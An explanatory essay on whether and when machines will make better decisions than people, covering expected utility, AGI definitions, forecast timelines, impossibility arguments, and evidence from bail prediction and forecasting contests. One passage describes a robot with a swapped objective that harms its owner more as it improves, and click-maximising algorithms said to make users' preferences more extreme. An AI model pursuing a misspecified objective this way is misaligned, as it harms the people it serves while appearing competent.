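# Will AI make better decisions than people, and can anyone say when?

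## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to perceive, learn, reason and act. The field officially began with a summer programme at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its long-term goal has always been a machine at least as versatile as a person. Researchers still disagree about whether and when they will reach that goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has given one of the best-known answers. He says that machines will probably come to make better decisions than people, but that nobody can say when.

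### Russell's argument

Decisions tend to improve when the decision-maker knows more and looks further ahead. In his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell observed that programs playing the board game Go already looked further ahead than people can. He also expected machines to learn to read with understanding, and soon afterwards to have read everything people have ever written. He concluded that a machine with that much information and foresight would make better decisions than people in the real world. The slides for his 2020 lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, list the same conclusion under the word "Eventually" and give no year.

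Russell did not think that the methods of the time would be enough on their own. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that several breakthroughs must come first, meaning new ideas that make an ability possible, as opposed to more computing power or data for a known method. He told Carnegie Council (2020) that nobody yet knew how to give machines a range of human intellectual tools, such as building new concepts on old ones. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he called it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data and computing power would be enough, and described the missing breakthroughs as "inherently unpredictable". He endorsed a 1977 estimate of five to 500 years by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. He still expected success, because money and talent were pouring into the field and he knew of no fundamental obstacle.

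The argument depends mostly on whether breakthroughs are needed. If progress requires ideas that nobody has had yet, no one can predict when they will come. If larger versions of known methods turn out to be enough, the outcome becomes more likely and its date easier to estimate, because trends in spending and computing power can be extrapolated. Russell made a partial concession to the newer systems when he told CNN (2023) that large language models, programs that learn from massive amounts of text to process and generate language, could be one step towards general-purpose AI.

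### What makes one decision better than another

In a passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) quotes, Russell equates the quality of decisions with "the expected outcome utility of actions taken". Utility is a number that measures how strongly the decision-maker prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

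EU(a) = Σ P(s | e, a) × U(s), summed over all outcomes s

Here a is the action, e is the decision-maker's evidence, P(s | e, a) is the probability of outcome s given e and a, and U(s) is the utility of s. The best decision is the action with the highest total of P(s | e, a) × U(s) across all outcomes. One decision-maker decides better than another if, given the information available, its choices can be expected to achieve the objective more fully.

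The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The utilities are these:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

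With a forecast that is never wrong, the walker takes the umbrella on wet days and gets 5, and leaves it on dry days and gets 10. The expected result is now 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Better information has raised it from 5 to 7, although the walker's preferences haven't changed.

Foresight improves decisions in a different way. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on the way out and 90% on the way home, and the same utilities apply to each leg. A walker who considers only the way out will leave the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 8 and taking it has 5. Over both legs, leaving it yields 8 + 1 = 9 and taking it yields 10, so a walker who considers the whole trip will make the better choice and take it.

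The definition judges a choice by what the decision-maker could expect at the time, so carrying an umbrella was not a bad decision just because the day stayed dry. It also does not require calculation. Russell points out in *Human Compatible* that blinking to protect the eye from a finger is rational, even though it involves no calculation. He adds that people cannot be perfectly rational, since they cannot even find the right moves in chess, and life is far more complicated. A machine could therefore make better decisions than people while still falling far short of perfect rationality.

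"Better" always means better for some objective, and the formula doesn't test whether that objective is good. Suppose someone programming an umbrella-carrying robot swaps two entries in the table by mistake, so that the robot values "wet" at 10 and "dry and free" at 0. If the robot knows only that the chance of rain is 60%, it leaves the umbrella at home, and its owner's expected true utility is 4. With the perfect forecast, it leaves the umbrella at home on every rainy day and brings it on every dry one, so the owner's expected true utility falls to 2. The same forecast raised expected utility by 2 points for a walker with the right objective.

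Russell makes this point in his slides: "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" His example is social media, where he says algorithms built to maximise clicks learned to make users' preferences more extreme and so more predictable. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* doubts this, citing studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers. The argument does not depend on that example. Greater skill also does not correct a faulty objective. Russell remarks in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a self-driving car will not start refusing certain addresses because it has become a better driver. A forecast that machines will decide better than people is therefore about competence, not about whether people will like the results.

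### General-purpose AI, HLMI and AGI

A machine can make better decisions than people in one field and be useless in another. Researchers use several similar-sounding terms for claims about every field, but the terms refer to different thresholds.

General-purpose AI is Russell's term in *If We Succeed* for a system that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people, or groups of people, can perform well. The definition emphasizes learning, so the system must be able to pick up a task it has not encountered before.

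The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is the qualification. An older questionnaire, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used the same term for something much less demanding, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

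Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, takes it to mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the leading laboratories each circulate a working definition that suits their own plans.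 Even "human-level" is vague, because people differ greatly in schooling, talent and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no standard human for a machine to equal.

These differences can put years between one threshold and the next. Imagine a system that does all office work better than nearly every professional, at three times the cost. It would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI but fail the stricter version of HLMI on two counts: it costs more than a human worker, and it cannot wire a house. A machine that could do every existing job, but only after long, separate training for each, would still not be general-purpose AI, because it could not learn a new job quickly. Adoption adds a further delay, so Sarma and colleagues treat technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate forecasting targets. They also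 find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

The wording of a question alone can affect forecasts as much as its substance. Grace and colleagues got a typical date of 2047 when they asked about automating all tasks and 2116 when they asked about automating all occupations, and they could not explain the difference.

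### Why there need be no moment of overtaking

In *If We Succeed*, Russell argues that there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes people, because intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. No such scale could rank a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan, against a chess program, for which the reverse is true. He expects that by the time machines are competent in every branch of thought, they will be far ahead of people in many of them because of their speed, memory and capacity to take in information.

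*A Definition of AGI* found such an uneven profile when it applied human psychological tests to the models of its day. They did well on tests that relied on knowledge and poorly at storing long-term memories. Overall scores rose quickly, from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 57% for its successor GPT-5, but each score is an average that hides this unevenness.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, draws the stronger conclusion that "smarter than humans" means nothing if intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Kelly is right that abilities do not line up on one scale, but Russell's reply works because, under the definition of a better decision, two decision-makers who face the same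 choice with the same objective can still be compared by the results each can expect. Russell's forecast then becomes a long series of comparisons. Machines may win them at widely separated times, and may have won some decades ago.

### Possible, probable, and probable by a date

People often confuse three claims about AI making better decisions than humans: that it is possible, that it will probably happen eventually, and that it will probably happen by a stated year. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

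To argue that superhuman machines are possible, Russell asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The question is hard to answer, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls such machines impossible. It does not show that anyone will find the right arrangement.

"Eventually" therefore also depends on people continuing to try and being able to come up with the necessary ideas. As evidence that they will, Russell cites the scale of the investment and the field's record of new ideas, but he writes in *Human Compatible*, "I am not saying that success in AI will necessarily happen."

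A dated claim needs all of this and a rate of progress. For example, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. If such a date passes without the event, the dated claim is wrong, but the other two are unaffected. Russell's remark that breakthroughs are unpredictable is a different kind of claim, about what forecasters can know. A forecaster can be sure that a breakthrough will come without knowing when, just as a geologist can be sure that a fault will slip one day without knowing the year.

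Forecasters call an estimate of when a milestone will be reached a timeline. It is best stated as a probability distribution over years rather than a single year. F(t) is the probability that the milestone has been reached by the end of year t, so F never falls as t increases. The median year is the one in which F reaches 0.5, when the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. The outcome is probable by 2040 if F(2040) is above 0.5, and probable eventually if F passes 0.5 in any year. If F levels off at 0.4, the forecaster takes the possibility seriously but has no median year. Two forecasters can share a median of 2050 while one is confident to within five years and the other would not be surprised by 2030 or 2150.

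The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026 separates whether AGI will arrive from when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065, so the odds become even somewhere between those years. Grace and colleagues built their timeline differently. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each set of three and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so this method cannot represent the view that the milestone will never come.

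## Why expect machines to decide better than people eventually?

Russell's argument that machines will eventually decide better than people draws on physics, the advantages of computers over brains, and money. Physics bears on whether anything could decide better than a human brain. The advantages of computers suggest why a machine would surpass people rather than only match them, and money gives people a reason to keep trying until they build one. Several philosophers and scientists reply that building such a machine is impossible.

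### The physical argument

The argument from physics is short:

1. The brain is a physical system, and people's ability to make decisions comes entirely from its physical workings.
2. Nothing suggests that the brain is the best decision-making system that the laws of physics allow.
3. Therefore a better one is probably possible.

Even some firm sceptics accept that the mind is physical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machines will never match human intelligence, yet they call their position a version of strict materialism.

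The brain may also not be the best possible system, because it evolved under tight limits on energy. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) quotes the science writer Ed Yong's observation that vision uses energy even when an animal's eyes are shut, so no animal can sense everything well. A data centre, by contrast, can draw on a power station. On the other side, the AI100 organisation's report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* called superhuman robots probably impossible, but Russell points out that it gave no argument or evidence.

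A more ambitious version of the argument includes a method, which is to simulate the brain on a computer. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If that is true, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith object that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all of that.

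The physical argument is about better systems, so it doesn't depend on copying a working brain exactly, which the objection makes look hopeless. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. But the argument has a gap, because it does not show that the better system would be a digital computer, and several opponents object to computers in particular.

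### The advantages of computers

Russell expects machines to have more information and foresight than people because computers can take in, store and process far more than brains can. Machines can also copy whatever another machine learns.

Computers can take in far more information than people can. In 2022 Russell noted that language systems took a few days to process thousands of times more text than any person has ever read. He also expected satellite images to let computers detect every object on Earth 50 centimetres or larger every day, weather permitting.

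Copying matters because machines often compete with organisations, which know more than any of their members. That knowledge requires years of training for each specialist and layers of management to coordinate them. Russell expects every general-purpose machine to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills, so that building a bridge would no longer take many specialists and subcontractors.

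Capacity helps little without a way to use it, though. Russell judged that the same systems that had processed so much text had a brittle, "often parrot-like" understanding of language. Speed alone also helps little. If a decision-maker has ten options at every step, there are 10ⁿ possible plans of n steps, so a machine that checks plans a thousand times faster than a person can plan only three steps further ahead in the same time. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many to check one by one, so AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world champion Ke Jie in 2017, had to learn which moves were worth examining.

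The advantages of computers make it unlikely that machines would stop at the human level if they reached it, though they don't guarantee that machines will learn to reason well about everything. If a person had one day to settle a question, a machine that reasoned equally well but a hundred times faster could give it the equivalent of a hundred days' thought.

### The argument from incentives

Russell expects people to keep working on general-purpose AI because it would be worth so much. To put a figure on the prize, he imagines that it gives everyone on Earth a living standard that would count as respectable in a rich country, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and at a discount rate of 5% a permanent yearly gain is worth the yearly amount divided by 0.05:

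($750 trillion − $76 trillion) / 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion

If the technology takes ten years to phase in, Russell's total falls to $9.4 quadrillion, and if it takes twenty years, to $6.8 quadrillion.

A discount rate of 10% would halve the result. The calculation also assumes that output would otherwise stay at $76 trillion forever, but this makes little difference. Output per person rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, or about 1.2% a year. If world output grew at that rate without AI, the gain would still be worth about $13 quadrillion.

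More importantly, the calculation leaves out the cost of the robots, energy and raw materials, and who would receive the money. Russell himself warns that companies or countries may hoard the technology. Investors care about their own share of the gain rather than the total. Even so, a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving a thousandth of the gain would be worth $13.5 billion.

This explains why people would keep paying for research, but it is not evidence that the research will succeed. A perpetual motion machine would also be worth a fortune, and Rapaport reports that Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to one.

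### The condition hidden in "eventually"

Even if success is possible and people keep trying, they may never succeed. Let the hazard rate hₜ be the chance that success comes in year t, given that it has not come before. The chance that it never comes is the product of all the yearly chances of failure:

P(never) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

If the chance of success is a steady 1% a year, it reaches 63% within one century and 95% within three, and keeps rising towards certainty. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1% but halves every ten years, because the easier ideas run out or funders lose patience, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 18%. Saying "eventually" therefore assumes that research continues and that its yearly chance of success, if it falls, does so slowly enough that the yearly chances still add up without limit.

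Russell counts on the inflow of money and talent, and he expects new applications to keep exposing the limits of old techniques, which gives researchers a reason to look for new techniques. War, economic collapse or a lasting ban could still stop the research. Russell mentions the fictional bans on intelligent machines in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune*.

If the task were impossible, the yearly chance of success would be zero from the start. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of that can be at most 90% confident that machines will eventually succeed. If the yearly chance of success would otherwise be 1%, a century of failure should raise the probability that the task is impossible from 10% to about 23%. Confidence in eventual success therefore depends partly on how good the arguments for impossibility are.

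### Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument against thinking machines starts from a result that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed how to construct a formula G for any system that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and strong enough for simple arithmetic. G amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself, so it cannot prove G, and G is true.

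In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) argued that every machine is a formal system in concrete form, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot prove but that people can see is true. He concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of the physicist Roger Penrose's later version, which starts from the premise that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician knows this reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and it remains sound when we add the assumption that the mathematician is F. The mathematician can therefore see that the enlarged system's own formula G is true. But by Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system cannot prove G, which contradicts the premise.

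Both versions require people to know that the system is consistent, because otherwise they cannot be sure that G is true. The article *Penrose–Lucas argument* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports the reply that people cannot prove their own consistency and are very likely inconsistent. It also cites Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, who wrote that nobody has proved that Gödel's theorem does not apply to people. Before Lucas wrote, Alan Turing had raised a different difficulty in a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009). He observed that the argument needs a machine that never makes errors, and that intelligence does not require this. A fallible machine can guess that G is true, just as a fallible mathematician can.

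The argument matters even less for decisions, because a machine that could not prove one peculiar formula might still choose medical treatments better than any doctor. It also doesn't rule out every kind of artificial mind. Lucas allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own. According to Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Penrose suggests that thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. If a brain can perform it, engineers might in principle build another device that does.

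### Skill that nobody can put into rules

Starting in the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that expertise is largely skill that experts cannot state as rules. Experienced drivers brake without consulting a rule, and any rule they tried to write down would leave out most of what guides them. Most AI programs of the time followed rules that people had written, so Dreyfus concluded that they would never match human skill.

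He was largely right about hand-written rules, but his conclusion does not extend to machines that learn without anyone stating the rules. For example, Russell describes robots that get better at grasping unfamiliar objects through reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

Landgrebe and Smith make a related argument that does apply to learning machines. They hold that practical intelligence works unconsciously and supports the rest of thought, and that no suitable training data for it could ever be available. This is a reasonable objection to systems that learn only from text, since nobody can learn to balance by reading. But a robot that acts and records what happens produces its own data, and Landgrebe and Smith do not show that such data must always be inadequate.

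### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue mostly from mathematics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they claim that a machine equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. In Rapaport's reconstruction of their argument, the only way to build one is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. The brain is a complex system whose many interacting parts keep adapting to one another and to their surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate predictive model of such a system.

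Their 2026 paper traces the difficulty to ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one path over a long time equals the average across all possible paths. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a repeated bet that multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Across many gamblers, average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a gambler who keeps playing wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. Nearly every gambler's wealth therefore shrinks towards zero while the average grows.

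Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to make few errors on past examples. Its designers then trust it with new cases, assuming that the same unchanging process generates both. People and societies keep changing, so a good record on past examples doesn't guarantee a good record on future ones.

That is a real problem, but people have no such guarantee either, and a process that is not ergodic can still allow good decisions. In Peters's bet, a gambler who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1.0125, a small but steady gain. Landgrebe and Smith rightly caution that real complex systems are much harder than this example, because nobody knows the probabilities in advance. The decision-maker has to estimate them, and the question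 is whether a machine could do that better than a person.

Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence shows at most that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems, while their conclusion requires that no mathematics ever could. Rapaport adds that they have no proof of this comparable to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Instead they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics was impossible.

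Rapaport also rejects the demand for a complete model. People drive and hold conversations with only partial knowledge, and they sometimes crash or miss a pun. A machine has to improve on that imperfect record.

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a computer's best possible emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only in part. Such a forecast is still useful. If it is right nine times in ten on both wet and dry days, it raises the expected result for the walker with the umbrella from 5 to 6.5.

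Landgrebe and Smith predict that constantly renewed tests, built from material that no model has trained on, will show that machines cannot handle anything new. But they also acknowledge that models achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of their training data. Those results are hard to reconcile with a complete inability to handle new material.

### The intractability proof

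A formal proof of impossibility in practice is what van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to supply. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, within a given size limit, that behaves roughly as people do. The standard is very low:

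Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance that a random guess would look human, n measures the complexity of the situation, and ε(n) is a small margin. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with n that no method could handle realistic situations.

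The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which another researcher had already shown to be intractable. A solver receives samples of inputs and outputs, knows that either some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than guessing, and must say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on these samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and answer "perfect" if it beat guessing. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

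The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data. Human behaviour has structure; for instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on arbitrary data, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

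Guerzhoy shows that if the proof were valid, it would also rule out things machines can already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced by "the correct labels for pictures in ImageNet", a standard image collection, the same steps would prove that machines cannot learn to classify those pictures, which they learned to do years ago. The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

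In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution, which is a physical process and produced creatures with language. If producing such creatures were intractable, either an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth or every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. This suggests that some process could produce human-level abilities in a feasible time. It does not show that a program could learn them from records of what people do, because evolution did not use such records.

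Even a valid proof would have been about imitating people, not about making better decisions than they do. A chess program much stronger than any person will make moves no person would make, so it may imitate human players poorly. Its moves are still better decisions because they are more likely to win.

### Chaos and missing data

Some limits apply to every decision-maker. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only 3.3 days, and measuring them a thousand times more accurately extends it by about ten. Some facts are also missing altogether, such as how a patient would have fared on a drug the doctor did not prescribe.

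Limits like these cap how good a decision can be. The walker with the umbrella cannot expect more than 7, the result with a perfect forecast, however intelligent the walker is. But the cap stops machines from overtaking people only where people have already reached it. Rapaport makes a similar point about complexity, noting that people face the same unpredictable world with partial models and manage imperfectly.

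Where people already decide as well as the available information allows, a machine can at best match them. No machine can beat a person at calling a fair coin toss, for example, so "better than people in every field" is false if taken literally. A more defensible claim is that machines will do at least as well as people in every field, and better wherever people fall short of that limit.

People may also keep an advantage when they know something the machine does not, such as what a friend told them in confidence. That advantage comes from access to information, not from better judgement, and it disappears if they share what they know with it.

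## On which decisions do machines already do better?

Formulas simple enough to work out by hand were matching or beating experts at some predictions by the 1950s, when AI research had barely begun.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared two ways of predicting how people would fare. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines the facts using weights derived from past cases. The studies covered matters such as college grades, reoffending by prisoners on parole and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. At the University of Minnesota, for example, counsellors who knew students' high-school rank and aptitude test scores, and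 could also interview them, predicted grades no better than a formula that used only the rank and scores.

In a preface added in 1996, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the many later studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way". *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 of these studies, in which formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. The formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

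One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer when it gets the same facts. Suppose a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. An expert weighs the facts in the same way, but tiredness or the memory of the last case shifts each verdict up or down at random. If these random shifts make up a quarter of the variance in the expert's verdicts, the expert's correlation is only 0.50 × √0.75, or about 0.43. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg demonstrated the effect in *Man versus model of man* (1970). For each of 29 clinicians, he fitted a formula to the clinician's own diagnoses, so that it copied how the clinician weighed the evidence but left out the random shifts. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

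Formulas can also weigh the facts better, because their weights reflect how closely each fact went with the outcome in the past. People tend to give vivid facts too much weight. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person they were judging.

A formula fails when something important is missing from it. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. A formula also needs a record of past cases that resemble the new ones. Even with such a record, diagnostic rules in medicine have rarely beaten doctors' own judgement in the few direct comparisons. Usually one misses fewer sick patients while the other correctly clears more healthy ones, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake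 is.

### Judges and bail

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a learning program with judges in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The data covered about 758,000 such decisions between 2008 and 2013. The researchers used part of the data to train the program to estimate that risk from the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race. They then tested it on other cases.

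Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. Judges also made mistakes in cases that were not close. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released from this group failed to appear.

To show that the program would have decided better, the researchers had to work around missing data. If a judge jailed someone the program would have released, nobody knows whether that person would have come back to court. Judges also see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves or whether any family came to the hearing. The people they jailed may therefore have been riskier than their records suggested.

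The researchers solved this by using the fact that similar cases went to judges who differed greatly in leniency. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since their behaviour was on record. The program then chose which of these people to jail as well, until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. Fewer of the people it left free failed to appear than of those the stricter judge released. This comparison works only for jailing more people, because jailing fewer would require guessing how people who were in jail would have behaved.

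To estimate the full effect of the program, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. The gains shrank but did not vanish when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than they looked. For 1,000 typical defendants, the results come to roughly this:

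| | People jailed | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 112 |
| Program, jailing as many people | 264 | 84 |
| Program, with as many failures to appear | 153 | 112 |

These are simulations of what would happen if the court followed the program every time. They are still strong evidence about this decision, because the program did better with less information than the judges had. Kleinberg and colleagues suspected that what judges saw in court mostly made their decisions less consistent.

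### Forecasting world events

The bail program had hundreds of thousands of similar cases to learn from. There is no such record for a question like whether a company will file to sell shares by March, so a forecaster has to find out what matters and weigh it each time. People were clearly better at this until recently.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", against a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the Pros, where zero would be a tie:

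| Season | Bots' score relative to the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 61% and giving it 50%, while a 0.26-point gap is roughly the difference between 50.1% and 50%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap about 94% of the time.

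The teams tied, but when Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Selecting the bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the Pros.

People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists the standings for 20 August, when a bot called laertes was first with 661 points and two people followed with 621 and 588. The contest was still running then, but in November *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the Cup as an example of AI equalling or beating the best people at traditional forecasting questions. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now considers them close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters,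 so he isn't a neutral judge, but the standings are public.

A third, more disputed comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others, the market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. A few months earlier, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters' error on those questions was 0.40,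 against 0.59 for the nearest AI system.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the July announcement. Its main objection is that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The AI systems also answered different questions, so the comparison requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. But a reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post pointed out that the benchmark also favors the humans in one respect, because it compares one AI system with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

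The Metaculus results largely resolve the objection about old forecasts, because a team of Pros competes every season and the bots have caught up there too. Good Judgment praises Metaculus for keeping its human forecasts up to date and cites reports that the Pros led "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but no longer in 2026.

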